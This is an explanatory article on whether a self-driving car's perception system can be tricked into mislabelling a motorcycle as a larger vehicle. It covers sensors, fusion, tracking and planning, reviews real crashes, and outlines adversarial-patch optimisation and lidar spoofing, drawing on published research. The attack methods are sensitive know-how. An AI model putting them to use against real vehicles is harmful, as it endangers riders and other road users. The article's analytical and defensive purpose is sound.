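# Can a self-driving car be deceived about what kind of vehicle it sees?

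## How does a self-driving car decide what kind of vehicle it is looking at?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, brakes and accelerates for some or all of a journey. The computer must keep track of what objects are around the car, where they are and how fast they are moving. Software called the perception system works this out from sensor data. Nearly all self-driving cars have cameras, and many also have radar, which bounces radio waves off objects, and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The perception system produces a list of objects, each with a type such as car, truck, motorcycle or pedestrian. Engineers call this type the object class.

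A self-driving car always infers a vehicle's class. An ordinary motorcycle doesn't signal its class to other cars, so the software has to work it out from light, laser echoes and radio echoes, and a person who can alter those can in principle alter the result. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) covers 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on perception systems, published between 2019 and 2025. Most of the attacks make the system miss a real object or detect one that isn't there. There is little direct evidence on whether a small vehicle could make itself register as a larger one, and any answer has to start from how the inference normally works. The example used here is a motorcycle and rider 30 m ahead of the car in the same lane, seen from behind.

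### What each sensor records at 30 metres

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. The motorcycle appears as a narrow upright shape with a helmet, a tail light near the centre line and one visible wheel. A car in the same place would appear as a wide, low shape with a pair of tail lights, and a truck as a tall flat rectangle. The image therefore contains plenty of information about type, but no direct measurement of size. A motorcycle 0.8 m wide at 30 m fills the same width of the picture as a car 1.75 m wide at 66 m, or a truck 2.5 m wide at 94 m. The software has to tell these cases apart using other clues: where the wheels meet the road, how the view differs between overlapping cameras, how fast the shape grows as the self-driving car approaches, and how big objects of that type usually are. Because of the last clue, estimates of type and distance depend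 on each other, so a camera-only system that mistakes the type may misjudge the distance too.

Lidar measures distance directly. The sensor fires a laser pulse and times the echo, which takes 200 billionths of a second to return from a surface 30 m away. Many thousands of pulses in different directions yield a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces that sent light back. The motorcycle appears as a thin column of points with gaps around the rider's waist and the wheel, the car as a broad, low patch, and the truck as a broad, tall one. The points show width and height, but from directly behind, almost every pulse stops at the rear surface, so the software must estimate length from what it has learned about vehicles with similar backs. Rain, snow and fog scatter the pulses, as SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?* explains, and very reflective signs can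 distort the point cloud around them.

Car radar usually sends out chirps, short sweeps of rising frequency. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved to a higher frequency, and the gap between the two frequencies grows with the object's distance. For an object at a steady distance, R = c·f / (2S), where R is the distance, c the speed of light, f the frequency gap and S the rate at which the chirp rises. If the object is moving closer or farther away, the echo also shifts slightly from one chirp to the next (the Doppler effect), which gives the relative speed without comparing successive positions. The radar finds direction by comparing the echo across several antennas, but ordinary radar measures direction only coarsely.

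*Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Automotive Radar Spectra*, by Patel, Rambach and colleagues, describes a 77 GHz test radar with a bandwidth of 1 GHz and an antenna array 8.5 wavelengths across. By the standard rules of thumb, such a radar can separate two surfaces if their distances from it differ by at least 15 cm. Its resolution is much coarser in direction. Two objects at the same distance blur together unless they are about 7 degrees apart, which at 30 m means a patch 3.5 m wide. A motorcycle, a car or a truck can fit inside one such patch, so the radar data distinguish them mostly by the strength of the echo, its spread in depth and the extra Doppler shifts from turning wheels. Engineers state the echo's strength as a radar cross-section (an equivalent reflecting area). Newer imaging radars have finer resolution, and Waymo (2026) lists size among the things that the latest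 radar on its driverless taxis tracks.

The figures below for the three vehicles are rough calculations. They assume a 17-megapixel camera, the resolution Waymo gives for its newest model, with a view 60 degrees wide, and a lidar that fires every 0.1 degree horizontally and 0.2 degree vertically. The car has the width and height that Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) lists for the Cybercab, a two-seat driverless taxi. The other dimensions are typical values.

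| At 30 m, from behind | Motorcycle and rider | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width × height | 0.8 × 1.5 m | 1.75 × 1.41 m | 2.5 × 4 m |
| Width in the camera image | 110 pixels | 240 pixels | 340 pixels |
| Lidar points | at most 210 | about 430 | about 1,800 |
| Fits within one patch of the test radar | yes | yes | yes |

Patel and colleagues also tested how well software could name objects from radar alone. They drove a car among seven stationary objects, one example of each: a car, a motorbike, a bicycle, a baby carriage, a construction barrier, a garbage container and a stop sign. A neural network (software that learns patterns from labelled examples) tried to name each object from a small cut-out of the radar data. It was right about 65% of the time on single measurements, compared with 14% for random guessing. It did best on large objects such as the car, and tended to confuse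 the motorbike with the bicycle, another small vehicle. This is weak evidence about motorbikes in general, because the experiment used only one, which was parked, and it did not test attempts to disguise a vehicle.

### From a patch of data to a labelled object

Perception software has to find a motorcycle in the scene and identify it as one. For camera images, a neural network trained on pictures that people have labelled usually does both at once. Khan and colleagues write its output as a set of triples (b, class, s), where b is the bounding box, the rectangle drawn around the object; class is the label; and s is a confidence score between 0 and 1. For the motorcycle, the network might compute 0.91 for "motorcycle", 0.06 for "bicycle" and small scores for the other classes, and the software would keep the top label if its score cleared a threshold. The designers choose a fixed list of classes,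 so an odd-looking object either gets the label that fits it best or is dropped because its score is too low.

The network's score for a class reflects how strongly the data resemble the training examples for that class, by the network's own internal measure, and a wrong label can have a high score. This makes it possible to create adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a trained model give a wrong answer.

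Networks that process lidar data draw a 3D box around a cluster of points. From behind the motorcycle, a network can measure the box's width and height but must largely guess its length, at about 2 m if the network has learned what motorcycles are like. If the same network mistook the cluster for the back of a truck, it would have reason to draw a box several times as long, extending over empty road. The object list stores the label and the size as separate entries, but the size can depend on the label.

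All of this happens many times a second, and the next step, tracking, links the results. For each object already on the list, the software predicts where the box should be a fraction of a second later, looks for a new detection near that spot, and updates the object's position, speed and size in a record called a track. A detection that matches no track starts a new one, and a track that goes unmatched for long enough ends. A track can continue while its object is hidden. Waymo (2021) describes a car that disappears behind a slow truck on a freeway, which Waymo's software still treats as possibly there before changing lanes.

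Tracking an object over time also makes its label more stable. Radar reflections change sharply with the angle of view, so in the experiment by Patel and colleagues the predicted class could jump from one measurement to the next. They had the software take a majority vote over the preceding four seconds, roughly 70 measurements, and many of the confusions disappeared. Their objects stood still and never changed type, which is the easiest setting for a vote. Still, a trick that works in one frame out of ten would fail against such a vote. A motorcycle would have to look like a larger vehicle in most of the measurements over several seconds, while the distance and angle kept changing.

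The list of tracks then goes to the software that predicts what each road user will do next, and to the planner, which picks a path and a speed. A last stage turns the plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Khan and colleagues point out that each stage relies on the output of the one before it, so an error in perception can affect the braking.

Current cars depart from that textbook arrangement. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one network takes in camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects along with "embeddings", long strings of numbers that carry sensor information in a form no person could read. A second network, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, uses camera data to handle rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed a third component that predicts other road users' behaviour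 and proposes paths, and a separate layer checks the proposed path. In such a car, a wrong label would reach the planner along with other data from the same sensors. An outsider cannot tell whether those data would correct the mistake or contain it too.

Tesla has moved further from the textbook design. It replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, which also argues that people exaggerate the contrast with Waymo. Designers train an end-to-end system to perceive and make driving decisions together, with sensor data going in and driving commands coming out. Such a system doesn't have to pass a word like "motorcycle" from one part to another, but it still has to respond differently to motorcycles and trucks. It therefore still makes sense to ask whether the system can be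 deceived, though the error would show up in the car's behaviour more than in any label.

### Early and late fusion

A car with several kinds of sensor has to combine their data into one account of the scene. Engineers call this sensor fusion, and it has two basic forms. Early fusion joins the raw data, or features that software has extracted from them, before the software labels any objects. In late fusion, each sensor's software produces its own list of objects, and the car then merges the lists.

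```
EARLY FUSION
camera image --+
lidar points --+--> one joint model --> one list of objects
radar echoes --+

LATE FUSION
camera image --> camera's list --+
lidar points --> lidar's list  --+--> matching --> one list of objects
radar echoes --> radar's list  --+
```

In early fusion, the software typically uses the known positions of the two sensors to project each lidar point into the camera image, so that the joint model receives colour and distance for the same spot on the motorcycle. This requires precise calibration and a lot of computing. The model learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor's data, and its designers may not know exactly what it would do if the data conflicted.

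Late fusion uses an explicit rule to decide whether two detections are the same object. A common test is intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The score ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose the camera software has mistaken the motorcycle for a car and drawn a car-sized box, while the lidar software has drawn a motorcycle-sized box in the same place. With the dimensions in the table above, the two boxes score 0.44. If the designers require 0.5, the software does not match them and needs another rule to decide whether the road holds a car, a motorcycle or both. Khan and colleagues regard such rules as targets themselves, since an attacker who knows how the software settles conflicts can try to influence the outcome.

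Waymo's joint network is closest to early fusion by these definitions, although the company does not use the term. Its 2021 account gives an example similar to the motorcycle question, in which a camera correctly detects the shape of a stop sign, but lidar data show that the "sign" is a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus. It is harder to say how often a second sensor helps against someone who has prepared for it.

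### Four kinds of deception

Attacks on perception differ in the error they are meant to cause. Some make the car detect and respond to an object on an empty stretch of road. Others hide a real object, so the car doesn't detect it. A few shift an object's bounding box, so the car places it in the wrong spot or the wrong lane. In a misclassification attack, the car detects the object in about the right place but gives it the wrong class.

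Making a self-driving car register a motorcycle as a truck is a demanding case of changed type. Khan and colleagues, using traffic signs as their example, distinguish an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the label is wrong in any way, from a targeted one, which must produce a particular wrong label. Making the motorcycle register as "something larger" is a targeted attack, though the target is broad. The rider would also want the bounding box to grow, since a truck as narrow as a motorcycle is an obvious oddity. One way to do this would be to add false lidar points on both sides of the real motorcycle, using made-up data to change its type.

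In the review's coding of attack goals, hiding an object is by far the most common. The review codes only seven studies as changing an object's label, and only two of those as changing it to a label the attacker chose. Both of those two attacked traffic-sign recognition. As examples of misclassified vehicles, the review cites two lidar attacks, which it codes as untargeted. These counts depend on the definition used, and another table in the same review, with a looser definition, marks well over half of the studies as "object misclassification". The review describes no experiment that directly answers the motorcycle question, so most of the evidence has to come from similar cases.

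An attacker's options also depend on what they know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the full details of the model and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model and must rely on watching how the system responds or on a trick that worked against another model. Grey-box attacks fall in between. A rider facing a commercial robotaxi would normally be limited to black-box attacks. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks were largely confined to cameras, while lidar and radar attacks mostly assumed white-box knowledge.

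*Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, an earlier survey by Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), appears to disagree, since it classes physical attacks on sensors, including lidar and radar, as black-box. But the two refer to different kinds of knowledge. To blind a lidar or feed it a false echo, an attacker must understand the sensor but not the software behind it. Making the false echoes resemble a particular kind of vehicle is much easier if the attacker also knows what that software responds to, so this kind of attack is harder against a car whose software is secret. Field evidence is also scarce, as 15 of the 48 studies included any real-world testing.

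### Which sensors the cars carry in late 2026

The companies have taken different approaches. The sixth-generation Waymo counts below come from Waymo (2024), and the fifth-generation counts come from SlashGear. The information on Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, comes from Condon (2026), in *A Storm of Cybercabs*, and the information on the Cybercab's cameras comes from Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. The last row is based on *About Self-Driving*, a page in Tesla's owner's manual.

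| System | Cameras | Lidar | Radar | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, fifth generation | 29 | 5 | 6 | none |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 | none |
| Zoox robotaxi | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Tesla Cybercab | 8 | none | none | none |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | front, rear and both sides | not used | not used | required |

Waymo's cars also have outside microphones, mainly to pick up sirens. The company says that its sixth-generation sensors have overlapping views out to 500 m, and that lidar and radar compensate when rain or dirt limits the cameras. Tesla's earlier cars also mixed sensor types, combining eight cameras with a front radar and short-range ultrasonic sensors. Electrek's *Tesla announces it’s moving away from ultrasonic sensors* (2022) recounts that the company announced in 2021 that it was dropping the radar, and a year later that it was dropping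 the ultrasonic sensors. Someone trying to pass off a motorcycle as a truck would have to fool one type of sensor on a Tesla and three on a Waymo or a Zoox.

Condon put Waymo at more than 4,000 driverless cars in 14 cities in early September 2026, and Tesla at more than 200 in Texas and Florida. Tesla's number has been climbing, and Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* counted 158 Cybercabs on the Texas register about a month later. It also put Zoox at about 100 vehicles nationwide. Tesla's robotaxis in California still have a safety driver behind the wheel.

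Far more people own a Tesla than ride in a Cybercab, and owners are in a different legal and practical position. Tesla sells them driver assistance. On its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page, Tesla advertises that the cameras let the car change lanes while "avoiding bikes, motorcycles and other cars", but also states that the feature does not make the vehicle autonomous. Under the manual, the driver remains responsible throughout, and a cabin camera monitors whether the driver is paying attention. If the software mistakes a motorcycle for a truck, the driver is in a position to see the motorcycle and brake. A Cybercab has no brake pedal, but its passengers have a touchscreen and a stop button between the dome lights, which they can press to request that the car pull over.

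## What changes if the car gets the vehicle type wrong?

A wrong label matters only if it changes how the car drives. The planner can use an object's type to predict where the object will go, fill in dimensions the sensors can't measure, decide how much room to leave, and work out who goes first. Waymo and Tesla keep their planning rules private, but the public documentation for Autoware, an open-source self-driving software package, shows how such rules can work.

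### What the planner does with a type

To forecast the paths of vehicles and pedestrians, Autoware's *map_based_prediction* module needs each object's label and position and a map of the lanes. A truck in a marked lane will probably follow that lane, but a motorcycle may also slip between two lines of slow cars, so a good forecast has to allow more paths for the motorcycle. Autoware also offers a neural network for prediction, which puts motorcycles in their own category. The operator chooses which categories the network reports, and it outputs no path for an object in any other category.

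The size a self-driving car assumes for another vehicle affects how much free space it detects around that vehicle. Suppose a motorcycle is in the middle of a lane 3.5 m wide. If the car represents the motorcycle as a box 0.8 m wide, that leaves (3.5 − 0.8) / 2 = 1.35 m on each side, while a truck-sized box 2.5 m wide leaves 0.5 m. A self-driving car 1.75 m wide fits through neither gap, so it would have to stay behind the motorcycle in both cases.

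The difference matters more for a car in the next lane. If the motorcycle's centre is 0.6 m from the lane line, a car in the middle of the neighbouring lane passes it with about 1.08 m of clearance. A truck-sized box around the same centre would extend 0.65 m over the line and cut the apparent clearance to about 0.23 m.

The car's response to a gap of 0.23 m depends on its settings. Autoware's *Avoidance module for static objects* gives example side margins for passing stationary objects: a "hard" margin of 0.2 m, a "soft" one of 0.3 m, and a hard margin of 0.7 m for parked vehicles. A planner with similar margins for moving traffic might slow down or move over for a truck that isn't there. Engineers can also set different margins for each type. An Autoware tutorial for a small vehicle reduces the soft margin around cars from 0.5 m to 0.3 m, and users can adjust the other types as they like.

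Some rules apply only to certain types of vehicle. Autoware's avoidance module checks whether cars, trucks, buses and trailers are merging into or out of the lane, but it doesn't check motorcycles. The module that makes the car stop for obstacles considers only the types of object on a set list, and it applies a separate side margin to unknown objects. Any sensible operator would put both motorcycles and trucks on that list, so mistaking one for the other wouldn't make the car ignore it.

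Vehicle type matters least for right of way. At a junction, traffic law generally gives priority based on position, signs and signals, so a truck has no more right to go first than a motorcycle. The rules are different for some road users, including pedestrians at crossings and emergency vehicles.

### Which mistake endangers whom?

Mistaking a truck for a motorcycle is the more obviously dangerous error. The box is 0.85 m too narrow on each side and may be many metres too short. A car overtaking the truck could start steering back into the lane while much of the truck was still beside it. The truck is far heavier than the car, so the people in the car are most at risk, along with anyone in the neighbouring lanes. The sensors would keep detecting the truck's side as the car drew level, which would give the software a chance to correct the box before a collision.

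Mistaking a motorcycle for a truck mostly causes delays. The car may wait for a larger gap, pass more slowly or give up on overtaking, and hold up the traffic behind it. But the mistake can also endanger the rider in at least two ways.

One way involves braking. A vehicle moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops in a distance of v² / (2a). At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a motorcycle braking at 8 m/s² stops in 25 m, and a loaded truck braking at 5 m/s² stops in 40 m. A planner can calculate its following distance as

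gap = reaction distance + own stopping distance − stopping distance of the vehicle ahead.

If the planner used the truck's figure for a motorcycle, the gap would be 15 m too short, and the car might hit the rider in an emergency stop. The braking rates here are assumptions, and a planner that assumed every vehicle could brake equally hard would not make this error.

A wrong label can also distort the car's estimate of distance, mainly in cars that rely on cameras. If the software judged distance mainly from the usual width of a vehicle's type, it would place a motorcycle labelled as a truck at 94 m instead of 30 m, and the car might brake too late. It would place a truck labelled as a motorcycle at less than 10 m instead of 30 m, and the car might brake hard for no reason. Real systems have other clues to distance, so errors this large would happen only if those clues failed too.

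### Three accidents with no attacker

Official documents describe three cases in which self-driving cars detected a road user but predicted its motion wrongly. Nobody was trying to deceive the cars, and only one case clearly involved a wrong label.

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and tracked her until the crash, but never labelled her a pedestrian.

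| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
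| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The changing labels led to wrong predictions because of the design of Uber's software. After each change of label, it did not use the object's earlier positions to calculate a new path, so a woman walking across the road was repeatedly treated as if newly detected. The software also gave each type a presumed goal. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. A steady label of "vehicle" would therefore have produced a wrong path too. To predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk, the software had to keep classifying them as a pedestrian.

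The NTSB's figures suggest that the delay left the test car too little room to stop. Uber limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 m to stop. The test car was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, but only about 22 m away when the software recognised an emergency.

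The label was one of several causes. The software then held back braking for a second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. Uber also had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable collision. The safety driver was looking down until about a second before impact. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed.

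On 23 March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Autoblog (2023) gave its speed as about 10 mph, and Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage and no injuries. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which covers software in 300 vehicles, the car had detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front as the bus pulled out. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow, even though the bus was slowing down. Cruise did not report that the car had misclassified the bus. The software relied more on its prediction of how an articulated bus moves than on the motion of the rear section, which it could still detect. Mislabeling a vehicle could cause similar harm if it led the software to predict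 the wrong motion.

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix, with the pickup at an angle and partly blocking the lane to the tow truck's right. A Waymo car hit the pickup, and several minutes later another Waymo hit it too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles and states that both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup. Neither document mentions a wrong label, but the second collision shows how an error can repeat across a fleet, because cars running the same software can misjudge an odd vehicle in the same way.

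### How an error reaches the brakes or dies out

In *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones to trace how deliberate errors spread through a self-driving system. They drew each attack as a chain from altered sensor data to a physical effect such as braking or a collision. An attack can fail at any link, and its success often depends on how precisely the attacker controls the error and how consistently the error persists from one sensor frame to the next.

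One of their experiments resembles the motorcycle case. Using recorded traffic from nuScenes, a public collection of real driving data, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" directly, without deceiving a sensor. Their tracking software handled each type separately, so it started a new track for the supposed motorcycle and discarded the car's original track after half a second. The new track was still too short for the prediction software to use, so the car had no predicted path. Uber's software had lost an object's history in much the same way.

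The outcome depends on the tracker. According to Zhang and colleagues, Autoware and Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, make it harder to match a detection to a track of a different type. Software that takes a majority vote on the label over several seconds should be less vulnerable. Without this protection, a disguise that worked only some of the time might be worse for a motorcyclist than no disguise, because each switch between "motorcycle" and "truck" could make the software lose the rider's history. It would then have the motorcycle's position but no forecast of where it was going.

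Prediction software can also make a detection error worse. It is hard to use a lidar attack to create a convincing false vehicle close to the car, where the software expects dense, detailed points. A false vehicle farther away is easier to create, and if it appears to be moving, the prediction software may forecast that it will cut in, causing the car to brake. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical experiment in which researchers placed objects around a parked car and distorted the lidar detections. The prediction software forecast that the parked car would move, which led to hard braking.

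Other parts of the software reduce the effect of errors. Tracking filters correct faults that last only a few frames, and researchers found it much harder to sustain a false prediction over six frames than to produce one in a single frame. Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its motion and may skip the prediction if the object is barely moving. Zhang and colleagues note that Apollo would therefore make no prediction for the parked car in that experiment. Combining sensors can also stop an error, but researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation (working out the car's own position) against combined sensors.

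There is even less evidence about wrong vehicle types. The review lists only one study under cameras mislabelling objects other than signs, and that study tested only detection, so it could not show whether a car would drive differently. Zhang and colleagues say researchers have barely explored attacks that make lidar, or cameras and lidar together, mislabel objects. They expect the effects of both to depend on the traffic situation. For instance, the wrong label might change nothing if the car was going to stop for the object anyway.

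### What would a rider, a prankster or an attacker gain?

A motorcyclist who tried to pass for a truck to get more room would gain little, because a self-driving car already has to avoid motorcycles. In the example with the neighbouring lane, the car might move over by some tens of centimetres. The rider would also risk the car following more closely or losing track of the motorcycle. The trick wouldn't affect human drivers nearby, who could still see a motorcycle.

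A prankster wants a visible reaction, such as the car stopping or taking a detour. Making the car mislabel a motorcycle is a poor way to get one, since a car responds to a slow motorcycle much as it does to a slow truck. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which ordinary objects at chosen locations made planning software brake or detour without any object being mislabeled. Sudden braking can cause a collision behind the car.

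Making a motorcycle register as a truck would usually be of little use to an attacker who wanted to cause a crash, because the mistake mostly makes the car more cautious. Making a truck register as a motorcycle, or making a vehicle's label flicker, could do more damage, but only at the right moment in the right traffic. Hiding a nearby object, or making the car detect one right in front of it that isn't there, affects braking more directly. That may help explain why far more of the published research is about hiding objects than about changing their type.

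### Designs that depend less on labels

An occupancy method lets the car avoid an object without classifying it. The software divides the surrounding space into small cells and estimates the probability that something fills each one. The planner rejects any path that passes through a cell that is probably full. With cells 20 cm across, the back of a motorcycle and rider would fill about 4 × 8 = 32 cells, and the back of a truck about 13 × 20 = 260. Changing only the label doesn't fill any more cells, so the motorcycle in the middle of the lane still has 1.35 m free on each side. To make it seem wider, an attacker would have to make the empty cells beside it seem full, as if another object were there.

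But a map of filled cells shows only the present, and the planner also has to predict which cells will be filled a few seconds later. Some occupancy methods estimate a speed and direction for each cell, which works well while an object keeps moving the same way but less well when a motorcycle is about to slip between lanes or a truck is about to swing wide for a turn, because each manoeuvre is typical of a particular type of vehicle. Uber's software shows the risk of having no type. It detected an "other" object in the road, treated it as stationary, and did not consider it an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

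A car also can't avoid every object it detects, or it would brake for drifting leaves and plastic bags. The software has to judge which objects matter, and it can judge wrongly. In May 2024, a Waymo car pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole that its perception system had detected. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that had to coincide for such a collision. One was that the perception system had given the pole "a low damage score". The name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do.

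In an end-to-end system with no separate tracker that sorts objects by type, a changed label can't erase a track as it did in the nuScenes experiment. But the system may have learned from clues such as outline and height to leave more room for trucks. A motorcycle that imitated those clues could then still change the car's behaviour.

Public documents from 2025 and 2026 don't show how much these designs reduce the car's dependence on type. The design Waymo described in 2025 still includes a list of objects. Zhang and colleagues excluded end-to-end driving from their analysis because they considered it unusual, although Tesla already uses it. Their account of how errors spread therefore applies best to the textbook design with separate modules, and applies less to the cars Waymo and Tesla now operate.

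## Can a motorcycle be made to look like a larger vehicle to a camera?

A camera can't measure size directly, because an object's width in the picture depends on its real width and its distance together:

w = f·W / Z

Here w is the width in pixels, W the real width, Z the distance and f a constant of the camera, about 4,120 pixels for the example camera used earlier. Two tail lights 0.3 m apart on a motorcycle 30 m ahead are 41 pixels apart in the image. Two tail lights 1.4 m apart on a car 140 m ahead are also 41 pixels apart. If the road is dark and only the lights show, the software needs information other than their spacing to tell the two vehicles apart.

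### Telling a near motorcycle from a distant car

The table compares the two cases for a camera 1.4 m above a flat road. The stereo row assumes a second camera 0.3 m to the side of the first, a spacing that *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes as common in self-driving cars.

| Clue in the image | Motorcycle at 30 m | Car at 140 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the tail lights | 41 pixels | 41 pixels |
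| Tyres' distance below the horizon | 192 pixels | 41 pixels |
| Width of a 3.5 m lane at that distance | 481 pixels | 103 pixels |
| Shift between the two stereo images | 41 pixels | 9 pixels |
| Gap between the lights after closing by 10 m | 62 pixels | 44 pixels |

Road position is a strong clue to distance when the software can find where the tyres meet the road. It gets weaker if the road dips or climbs, and at night the tyres may be too dark to make out. Stereo vision works without the road by comparing the pictures from two cameras, since a near object shifts more between them than a distant one.

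Software can calculate the time left before a collision, but not the distance, by dividing the gap between the lights in the image by the rate at which it grows. Suppose a self-driving car is 30 m behind a motorcycle and gaining on it at 2 m/s. The collision is 15 seconds away, just as it would be with a car 140 m ahead and a closing speed of 9.3 m/s. The lights spread apart in exactly the same way in both cases, so their motion doesn't show which vehicle is ahead. For braking, the time left matters more than the vehicle's size, so software that used this clue well could slow down in time even if it misidentified the vehicle.

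A network also learns clues that engineers didn't specify. It may respond to headlights reflecting off a helmet, or to lights that span less than a tenth of the lane, which is too narrow for a car in that lane. It is hard to check which of these clues a given network relies on, and darkness removes many of them.

### The Tesla crashes

Two motorcyclists died in July 2022 when Teslas hit them from behind at night. CBS News reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, suspected that driver assistance was on in both cars. In one crash, a Model Y hit a Yamaha V-Star at 4:47 a.m. in the car-pool lane of a freeway in Riverside, California. The other crash was in Draper, Utah.

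A theory about these crashes soon spread among motorcyclists. RideApart's *Here's Why Tesla's Autopilot Might Have A Problem Seeing Motorcycles*, drawing on a video by the channel FortNine, says both motorcycles were cruisers with low tail lights set close together, which Tesla's Autopilot software might have mistaken for the lights of a car much farther away. If so, a camera system has already mistaken a motorcycle for a larger vehicle, with fatal results and no attacker involved.

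This is geometrically possible but remains a conjecture, which RideApart calls "just a theory". On a flat road, the low mounting counts against it, because low lights 30 m away appear well below the horizon, while a distant car's lights appear close to it.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. In 59 of the 109 frontal crashes with enough data to judge, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. The agency's conclusion explains why the drivers didn't brake, but not how the software classified the object ahead, and the document doesn't mention motorcycles or tail lights. After Tesla's recall, NHTSA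 closed the investigation and opened another into whether the recall fixed the problem.

In April 2024 a Tesla hit and killed another motorcyclist, near Seattle. *Tesla that killed a motorcyclist near Seattle* (Krisher, 2024) reported that state investigators had found the company's "Full Self-Driving" system in use. The driver told a trooper that he had looked at his phone while the car was moving, according to ABC News' *Tesla in Seattle-area crash that killed motorcyclist was using self-driving system*. In July 2025 a Model X killed the rider of a three-wheeled motorcycle at a junction in Moraine, Ohio. Electrek's *A Tesla killed a motorcyclist on Autopilot/FSD, Tesla's own data confirms* (2026) matched the crash to a report in which Tesla told regulators that driver assistance was on. This crash happened at 8:15 p.m., before sunset, so it doesn't fit a theory about lights in the dark.

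NHTSA is also examining how Full Self-Driving performs in fog, glare and dust. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* describes incidents in which the system never detected the vehicle ahead or lost track of it. These incidents are official evidence that a camera-only system can miss a vehicle in poor visibility, but there is no comparable evidence that one has mistaken a motorcycle for a distant car.

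### Aiming a pattern at a label

Someone who wanted to cause such a mistake deliberately could try an adversarial pattern, which is an adversarial example printed or painted on a real object. For a chosen label, a computer tunes the pattern by solving

δ* = arg min over δ of the average over t of L( F( t(x, δ) ), "truck" )

The pattern is δ, and x is the scene containing the motorcycle. The function t combines them into one possible camera image, with a particular distance, angle and lighting. F is the network, and the loss L measures how far the network's output is from the label "truck". The computer starts from any pattern, works out which small changes of colour would lower the average loss across these possible images, makes them, and repeats this many times. This works best as a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the network, although the attacker can use a similar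 network instead.

Most work on vehicles has a different goal. *FCA* (2021), an early method for covering a whole car in camouflage, maximises the loss for the true label instead of minimising it for a false one. This pushes the network away from "car" without steering it towards anything else, so it usually reports no vehicle.

The loss is averaged over views because a pattern tuned to one photograph tends to fail when the camera moves. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the standard remedy, Expectation over Transformation, which tunes the pattern across many angles, distances and conditions at once. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the score for "truck". With this loss, a pattern that scores 0.99 in one view and 0.01 in nine others has an average loss of about 4.1. A pattern that scores 0.6 in all ten views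 has an average loss of about 0.5, so minimizing the average favors the second pattern.

A pattern that has to work from every view can use only features that stay visible in all of them. A design 0.3 m wide spans 41 pixels at 30 m but only 12 at 100 m, too few to show fine detail. Shade, glare and the printer's limited colours reduce the usable features further. The effect also has to last long enough for the wrong label to be the majority when a tracker combines labels from several frames.

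A camouflage pattern that works in one simulator can fail in another. *ACTIVE* (2023) reports that the FCA camouflage hid a car in its designers' own images, but that a detector found the car normally when it was fully rendered in a different graphics engine. A high score in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a pattern will work on the road.

### Tests with paper, paint and light

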